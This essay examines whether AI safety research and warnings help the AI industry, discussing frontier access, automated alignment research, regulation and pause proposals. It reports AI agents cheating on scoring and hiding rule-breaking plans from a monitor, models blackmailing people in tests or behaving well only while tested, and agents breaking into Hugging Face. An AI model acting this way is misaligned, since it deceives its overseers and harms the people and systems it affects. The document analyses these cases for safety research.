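If an alignment method made GPT-6.1 Astra safer and so allowed it to be released sooner, the method would have done what alignment research is for. When a regulator grounds an aircraft for a cracked wing, the engineer who repairs it gets the aircraft flying sooner, and nobody calls her reckless. But GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike an aircraft, might help fund and design a more dangerous successor. An alignment method that works on this model but fails on its successor may therefore do harm, even though it made this release safer.

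A worse case is a method that teaches the model to behave only while OpenAI is testing it. OpenAI would release the model just as early, but the fault would still be there. It would be in the position of the developer who believes the hazard is 0.1 when it is 0.5. Critics of safety work have their strongest argument here, and safety researchers have good reason to agree with them, because such a method would not make the model safe.

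How much time a good method saves depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If the company would have held the model back until somebody fixed the fault, the method is entirely responsible for the earlier release. If commercial pressure would have led the company to release the model by spring anyway, the method saves a few months at most and also spares the public a faulty model. Alignment research therefore speeds up a company more when the company takes its failed tests more seriously.

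OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that it responds seriously to failures, but only for weeks at a time. Its pause in reinforcement learning in August lasted two weeks, and it began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. It also did not wait for a model without troubling tendencies. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, had completed a simulated attack nobody asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards were part of what allowed OpenAI to release Astra.

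After the September pause, OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Bloomberg reported the same day, according to Reuters, that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. None of this shows whether the paused training has resumed, because the model could have written the manuscripts before the pause. OpenAI has said it will resume training only once it is confident it has additional safeguards. If it keeps to that, the people who build those safeguards will largely determine how long the pause lasts.

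## Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Many safety researchers at AI companies argue that some dangers and some remedies appear only in the most capable models, so people who care about safety must work where those models are. For example, whoever repairs GPT-6.1 Astra will have to run it, and for now only OpenAI can allow that. The researchers use this argument to justify their jobs, and sometimes the companies themselves. If they are right, some of what safety-minded people did to speed AI up, such as funding laboratories and training GPT-3, was necessary to do the research at all, but it is much harder to excuse if they are wrong.

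### The case for working at the frontier

The best-known statement of the argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company explained that it exists largely because it believes "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It gave four reasons:

1. The most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can hardly study them in anything weaker.
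2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.
3. Researchers want to make future models safe, so they need to see how their methods hold up as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

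Sam Altman had made a similar argument that February in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." His example of progress in alignment was the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and in that case the two are hard to separate. He added that safety progress should rise relative to capability progress, but didn't explain how to measure either.

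Anthropic admitted that it faces a difficult trade-off. Safety research might hasten the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the document, Matuschak found this unpersuasive because the company never discusses incentives or explains why its founders, funders and employees would resist the great pressure they will all face to accelerate.

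Needing a capable model for research also doesn't necessarily mean having to build one. A researcher can rent another company's model, or test it under an agreement before release. Her access would be more limited, since a customer usually can't retrain the model or examine its internal computations. She could also wait a year or two, when cheap models tend to match the abilities of today's best, but by then the public would already have been living with any danger she wanted to warn them about.

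People who reject the argument think theory and weaker models are enough for most safety research. One safety researcher, commenting on a draft of Altman's post, agreed that safety and capabilities are often connected. But he thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, alignment researchers would have many years of work to catch up on, much of it understanding the models they already had. On this view, a pause would help safety, and it would not take existing models away from anyone.

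A LessWrong commenter objected that doing safety research on less capable models would be like trying to make a modern jet engine more reliable with only Second World War propeller planes to work on. The commenter supposed that a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. It would then have only a 42% chance (0.75³) of still working after three generations, so somebody has to test it on the new models. The need to test new models carefully is a poor reason to build them sooner.

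### A count of 477 papers and posts

In September 2026 a LessWrong contributor tried to test the two views against the published record. The data were 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each one, along with details of the best language model available at the time, and scored how much the main result depended on advanced AI:

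1. The result needed no experiments on AI models, for example because it was a mathematical proof.
2. Smaller, older or specialised models were enough.
3. More capable models made the work substantially stronger, but the main finding also held in weaker ones.
4. The result depended on something only a frontier model could provide.

It scored 477 of them and found too little evidence to score the other 44. The analysis counted a contribution as highly cited if it ranked in the top quarter by citations per year.

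| | All scored work | Highly cited work | Work from frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither needed nor much helped by stronger models (scores 1 and 2) | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| Strengthened by more capable models (score 3) | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% |
| Needed a frontier model (score 4) | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

Only 13 contributions needed a frontier model, and using one didn't by itself count as needing it. For example, *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper on whether AI agents would blackmail people in test scenarios, included Claude Opus 4 and o3, which were among the best models then available. It scored 3 because the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed people, in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Testing the best models made the finding more relevant to the products people were using, but the researchers could have discovered the behaviour without them.

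This example also shows that a "weaker" model may be only slightly weaker. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months before Claude Opus 4 came out, and no model from 2020 could have carried out the blackmail. The study is therefore good evidence that safety researchers rarely need the best model available, but much weaker evidence that they could have done the same work if everyone had stopped building better models years earlier. The share of work with a score of 1 or 2 was 88.0% for 2019 to 2022 and fell to 61.3% in 2023, probably because researchers then had capable chatbots to experiment on. It has hardly changed since, while the share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

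Some of the results do favour the companies. Highly cited work was more likely to need a frontier model, and frontier companies contributed to 52.0% of it, compared with 36.3% of all the work whose origin was known. Privileged access to models may be part of the reason, but these companies also have more computing power, can pay more for good researchers and get more attention for their work. Of the 330 papers for which access could be compared, only 1.8% relied entirely on models available only inside a company. Most used a mixture of open and closed models.

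The need for strong models varies a lot between kinds of research. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Most of the work on tests and benchmarks scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring potentially untrustworthy AI systems needed frontier models most often, in 8.9% of cases, which makes sense because safeguards against sabotage are hard to test on models too weak to carry it out.

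The scores are rough. The contributor checked ten by hand and agreed with the machine on five. The other five differed by only one level, and none of those disagreements involved a score of 4. When GPT-5.6 Sol rescored a sample of 100 contributions with instructions slanted towards finding dependence on frontier models, it still gave only 5% of them a 4. Citations are also a poor measure of worth, since work on fashionable topics or from famous employers gets cited more.

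A larger difficulty is that people choose research they are able to do. A student without access to a frontier model picks a question she can answer without one, and her paper then counts as evidence that such access is unnecessary. Companies may also have done unpublished work on their best models. The analysis doesn't estimate what would have happened to safety research if capabilities had advanced more slowly, and it can't count papers about dangers that hadn't appeared by 2025. For example, nobody could have learned from GPT-2 how a swarm of agents would break into Hugging Face.

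### Models as safety researchers

Safety researchers used to want capable models mainly to study them, but many now want to use them to do safety research. In 2023, OpenAI already planned to use AI to come up with ideas for alignment in the longer term. It hoped to build systems that were better than people at alignment research and have them work out how to align their successors.

Anthropic has published two experiments of this kind. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In its announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that models were already helping to build their successors and asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much.

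The second experiment, from August 2026, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each kind. The agents tried to fix small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, chose one to try and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and copy what worked, and they continued for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to train on the benchmarks or on answers from a stronger model.

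For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the new training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raised a model's honesty rate from 40% to 85%, it closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.45/0.60). The researchers combined the three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets a combined score of zero.

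The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the originals in almost every case when an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

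Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%. That comparison exaggerates the agents' lead because it sets the best method from each run against the average human idea. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also had a single attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

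Each AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. A human researcher earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't improve their results.

Unlike RLHF, some of these fixes may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on three capability tests, but the samples were small, and a method could lose around 11 points without failing. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Customers would probably notice a loss that large.

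In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems. The result therefore doesn't show that the model Sonnet 5 trained was nearly as safe as the released one in other respects.

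A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The researchers warn that these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

### Which research automation helps more

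Anyone who replaced the ten sets of safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics and programming could use much the same system to search for more capable models. Anthropic has made the code public, but AI companies almost certainly have similar tools already, so the code probably does little to speed up AI development. The more serious objection is that this kind of automation suits capabilities research better than alignment research, because it needs a score to raise. Capabilities researchers have plenty of good scores, but there is no reliable test for the alignment problems that worry people most, such as a model that behaves well only until it is powerful. Chen and colleagues concede that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

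A forecaster on an effective altruist forum rated ten areas of safety and capabilities research on how easily AI could speed them up. The five capabilities areas averaged 6.45 on a ten-point scale and the five safety areas 5.21. Alignment theory came last, at 4.04. The ratings are one person's judgement averaged with those of several chatbots, so the exact numbers mean little. A commenter expected testing to hold up capabilities researchers, because once models can do tasks that take a week, testing an improvement may take a week too.

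Automation helps only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous AI is eight years away. Without automation, alignment researchers will have done eight of their ten years' work when dangerous AI arrives. If automation makes both kinds of research four times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in two years and they will have done the same eight years' work, but legislators will have had two years to act instead of eight. If capabilities research goes four times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, alignment researchers will have done four years' work.

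*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against relying on a period when AI can already do safety research but dangerous systems are not yet widely used. It predicts no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research on its own and the large-scale use of powerful agents, and argues that a single brilliant idea is unlikely to solve the problem anyway.

Companies could create such a gap by holding back their next models and using the current ones for safety research. Safety research may gain more from this than capabilities research would, since it is usually short of researchers, while the supply of chips limits the largest training runs. But the current models have to be safe enough to use. OpenAI's September pause also covered the use of its most capable models with tools, which presumably stopped those models from doing safety research as well.

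## Whether warnings of catastrophe help the industry

Critics think safety advocates' public warnings of catastrophe advertise AI companies' products, distract people from harm that AI is already doing, justify rules that small rivals can't afford, and encourage the United States to race China. Who benefits from a warning is a separate question from whether the speaker believes it. For example, a factory owner may sincerely want a stricter fire code and still profit when it forces a cheaper competitor to close.

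### Fear as advertising

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was no marketing stunt. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be both true and good marketing. Serazio argues that companies seeking record sums from investors need to sell a product of unprecedented power, and that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely also handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

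Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same complaint from the left. It borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who used it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The article accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%.

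The best-known reply is that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also points out that Dario Amodei was debating the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but Serazio and Jacobin never said he did, so it doesn't rebut their arguments.

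The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure. A company that thought such talk was good for sales would presumably encourage it. (It might also just want to control who speaks for it.)

In his own research, Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which suggests companies think these themes sell. Companies pay to show AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. Investors may want something different from television viewers, but nobody seems to have measured whether warnings make them invest more.

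Some warnings are much better advertisements than others. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. In 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and limited access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. That warning advertises a skill that a security department would pay for. A warning that a model ignores its instructions is worse advertising because it describes a defect, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over such a defect.

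Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that the investor Michael Burry calls the AI companies' push for a slowdown "self-serving". Sam Altman has said OpenAI won't sell shares to the public in 2026 because its current focus on safety makes this an "ill-advised moment". Burry thinks the delay also helps the company by strengthening the story that its technology is extraordinarily powerful. But if selling shares would be profiting from fear and waiting builds up that fear, neither choice would be evidence against his theory.

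Investors haven't been frightened off, at least. Three weeks after Coxon's post, OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion.

### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, thinks the environmental damage that AI companies do is the greater threat. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term dangers seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence make it harder to hold companies to account.

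In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

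The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second rise could be due to chance. People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

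In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, so the earlier drop may well have been chance.

These experiments show that ordinary readers can worry about both kinds of harm. But many people who complain of distraction are thinking of legislators, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money. A committee that holds a hearing on extinction can't use the same afternoon to discuss discriminatory hiring software, even if its members worry about both. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, whereas critics are complaining about years of coverage.

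Campaigners who tested messages reported that warnings about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more than talk of extinction does (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). They also wrote that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action. Coxon's post, with more than 170 million views, has since made that conclusion look less secure. Polling by David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that the importance the public gave to AI rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before. Even then, 80% of voters thought widespread job losses within five to ten years were at least somewhat likely, compared with 64% who said the same of a threat to humanity's survival.

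### Rules that large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few companies in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that AI is more like something people grow than something they make. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said his company agreed with the administration on many things.

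Regulation can favor large companies over start-ups, as Sacks suggested. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for an audit that costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. The large company might support the law only because it burdens smaller competitors more, or because it fears a catastrophe, but the start-up goes out of business either way.

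Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Supporting such a law would be a poor way for a large company to burden start-ups, though legislators could lower the threshold later.

 

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's claim a convenient line for accelerationists and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, and what Amodei was saying in 2013 is better evidence for the same conclusion. Their sincerity also doesn't change what a start-up pays for audits. Albergotti quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse, because a company that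 worries openly about AI and builds it anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports that Sacks himself remains financially tied to a venture-capital firm with large stakes in AI. It also reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang advised President Trump against an industry-funded regulator, and that Trump dropped the idea. The three men opposed the regulator even though they would have been among those who benefited most if it had favored large companies.

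Safety advocates haven't always taken regulatory capture seriously enough. In the LessWrong discussion *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo comments that he has seen little writing by supporters of regulation on how capture might undermine their own goal. It easily could, because a captured regulator might approve a dangerous model, and the company could then cite the approval when anyone complained.

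### Open models

Warnings of misuse count most against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse a request for help with a weapon and cut off a customer who keeps asking. Once the parameters are public, users can train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall it. This is a serious safety argument for closed models, and it also suits the companies that sell access to them.

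Burry thinks a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source developers, who have been eroding their lead. Whether it would depends on which developers have to slow down. If the leading company is six months ahead of an open-weight rival and only the leader stops for six months, its lead disappears. A proposal would protect the leaders only if it also held back their rivals, for example by banning the release of parameters or requiring a licence to train large models. A limit on only the most capable models would help the rivals catch up.

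### The race with China

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited military and human-rights reasons, not misaligned AI. But people funded by AI safety donors had helped develop the policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, had published research on such controls.

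Safety advocates have since added their own argument, that if American companies are two years ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend six months testing a model and still be ahead, which they can't do with a one-month lead. They also argue that a treaty limiting AI would need something governments can count, and that governments can count chips because they are physical objects that few factories can make.

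Scott Alexander has used chip export controls to argue against the claim that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases his argument. The United States has about ten times China's computing power, and safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. A 2% increase would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times, while decisions about chip exports could put it anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to it.

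The arithmetic is persuasive if the inputs are right, but the argument assumes that America should stay ahead, a premise accelerationists use against safety advocates. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. A lead over China also doesn't give any single American company time to be careful, because OpenAI still has to worry about Anthropic. A government whose companies can't buy chips may also be less willing to sign a treaty with the government that blocked the sales.

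Export controls slow AI development in China and cost Nvidia sales, so they are hardly an accelerationist policy. But they also weaken foreign rivals of the American companies whose leaders support the controls. Their effect on how fast AI develops worldwide depends mainly on whether American companies use their lead to test their models or to race each other, and so far they have mostly raced.

### A service to the industry or a plot against it

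Jacobin and Marx think warnings of catastrophe make AI companies richer, while many on the right think they are a plot to hold those companies back. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that Trump and his allies see the warnings as an obstacle to economic growth and the stock market.

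Rules can slow AI and protect Anthropic at the same time. When a government limits the catch in a fishery and gives the quotas to existing boats, fewer fish are caught, but the boat owners may still grow richer because nobody new can compete with them. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei of wanting something similar, a slowdown that is also a cartel.

The two accusations do conflict over the total effect on speed, since warnings can't have made AI arrive both sooner and later overall. They may, however, have sped it up at some times and slowed it down at others. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky helped interest founders in AGI when few people took it seriously. By 2026 the industry had all the attention it needed, and the newest warnings were more likely to bring it regulation. The effect also differs between companies. A slowdown might suit a company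 that leads the field, but it would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to the leader and its competitors.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed case for a plot comes from The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. In October 2026 it alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said they used the Hugging Face attack, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over AI policy.

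Much of the article lists connections that a reader could check. Page Hedley, who helps lead one of the two nonprofits that supported the letter, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the movement. Encode AI, the other nonprofit, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. People with long histories in effective altruism founded METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. The article also names several shared donors and lists marriages and former romances.

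These links show that the people involved belong to a small community with a few large funders, which most of them would admit, but the links are weak evidence of a plan. If one foundation supports 80% of the organisations in a field, two organisations picked at random will share that funder 64% of the time, even if they have never spoken. The article's standard for membership is also loose. It counts the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute as an effective altruist, although his institute exists to promote technological progress. By the same standard, the newspaper's investigation would be part of a campaign by Thiel because of who founded the newspaper, which would be an equally poor inference.

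The evidence about Coxon's publicity is better. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, shared the thread within 15 minutes. Somebody had clearly prepared the announcement. That doesn't show that anyone planned the whole sequence of events, which began in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has confirmed the attack, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on investigators from the movement.

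A simpler explanation is that people who had wanted a slowdown for years saw an opportunity. The 2026 proposal was nine years old. Alexander, quoting the *New Yorker*, recounts that Amodei hired Hedley at OpenAI in 2017, and that Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see this as a way to make money. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

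The Stanford Review ends by asking whether safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", but never says what those might be. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) is also very critical of the campaign, but still thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

A more specific objection is that Coxon may have had professional help in coming forward. He says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. On 9 September a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) recounts a report by the news site Pirate Wires that a communications firm, DEY., was trying to book an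 interview for him that day. Two people with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him.

If they are right, his answer on Fox News was misleading. His claim to the *Washington Post* was narrower. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and an email from the following day doesn't contradict that. Critics treat the fact that DEY. represents Yudkowsky as a sign of a common plan, but according to Asianet Newsable, its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who thinks Yudkowsky's warnings help the companies he wants to stop.

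## Where safety advocates have opposed the industry

People's reasons for warning about AI are harder to check than what they demanded, what they sacrificed, who opposed them and whether anything changed. Since 2023, safety advocates have called on AI companies to stop or slow down, helped to write state laws, funded election campaigns and given up valuable shares. Some of these actions required almost no sacrifice, and a petition that nobody resists is weak evidence of serious opposition to the industry. Others led AI investors to spend tens of millions of dollars in response.

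### Four calls to stop or slow down

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they weren't asking anyone to give up AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale.

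The institute believed that the leading companies would like a pause but each felt pressure to keep up with the others. A public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is a sensible remedy for the coordination problem behind technocapital, but no company made the promise. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. More than 1,800 chief executives had signed by the end of March. Few of them can have given anything up by signing, since the institute described the companies able to train such models as "a very small pool".

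Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked for far more in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty under which no country may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. On the book's website they published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which includes these limits:

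- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations (single calculations) to train a model, or more than 10^23 to give an existing model further training.
- Anyone who plans a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first report it to a new international agency, which can inspect the code and order a pause.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.

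The chip limit reinforces the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, and probably nearer four, because chips rarely run at full speed during training. Someone might hide a cluster that small, but breaking the training limit with it would take years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) worked out a similar plan in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the United States and China leading it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the agreement's limit, so it would be illegal to train even that fairly cheap model from early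 2025 the same way again. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, America's lead and a good deal of investors' money, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

A limit on computing would not have stopped RLHF. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10^21 operations, which the draft treaty would let anyone do without permission. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. PauseAI, a campaign group, suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of such methods, and cites the transformer as a published idea that made training much more efficient. So the people who want a halt take capability spillovers very seriously, and their policy might have forbidden some of the research for which critics fault the safety community.

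The Future of Life Institute organised another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Unlike the draft treaty, the statement sets no computing limit, so a company could keep training larger models and deny that the next one will be a superintelligence. The statement's brevity probably helps explain how Hinton and Bannon could both sign it.

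"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signers at launch, all employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had 1,224. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reasons were that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that no company or country can safely hold back by itself.

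American officials had already shown that they could delay a product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company that can't sell a model can still use it internally to build the next one, and the signers were worried about this kind of progress.

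### Halting, pacing and staying inside

Some people whose research may have sped up AI signed the July letter. The signers include John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT; Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 RLHF paper; the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda; and Dario Amodei. The blogger Zvi collected signers' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, including one from Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

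Signing probably endangered few careers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter within a day. Even so, most employees didn't sign. A count on the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the size of each company, found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. (Those totals presumably include many people in sales, law and so on who have little to do with training models.)

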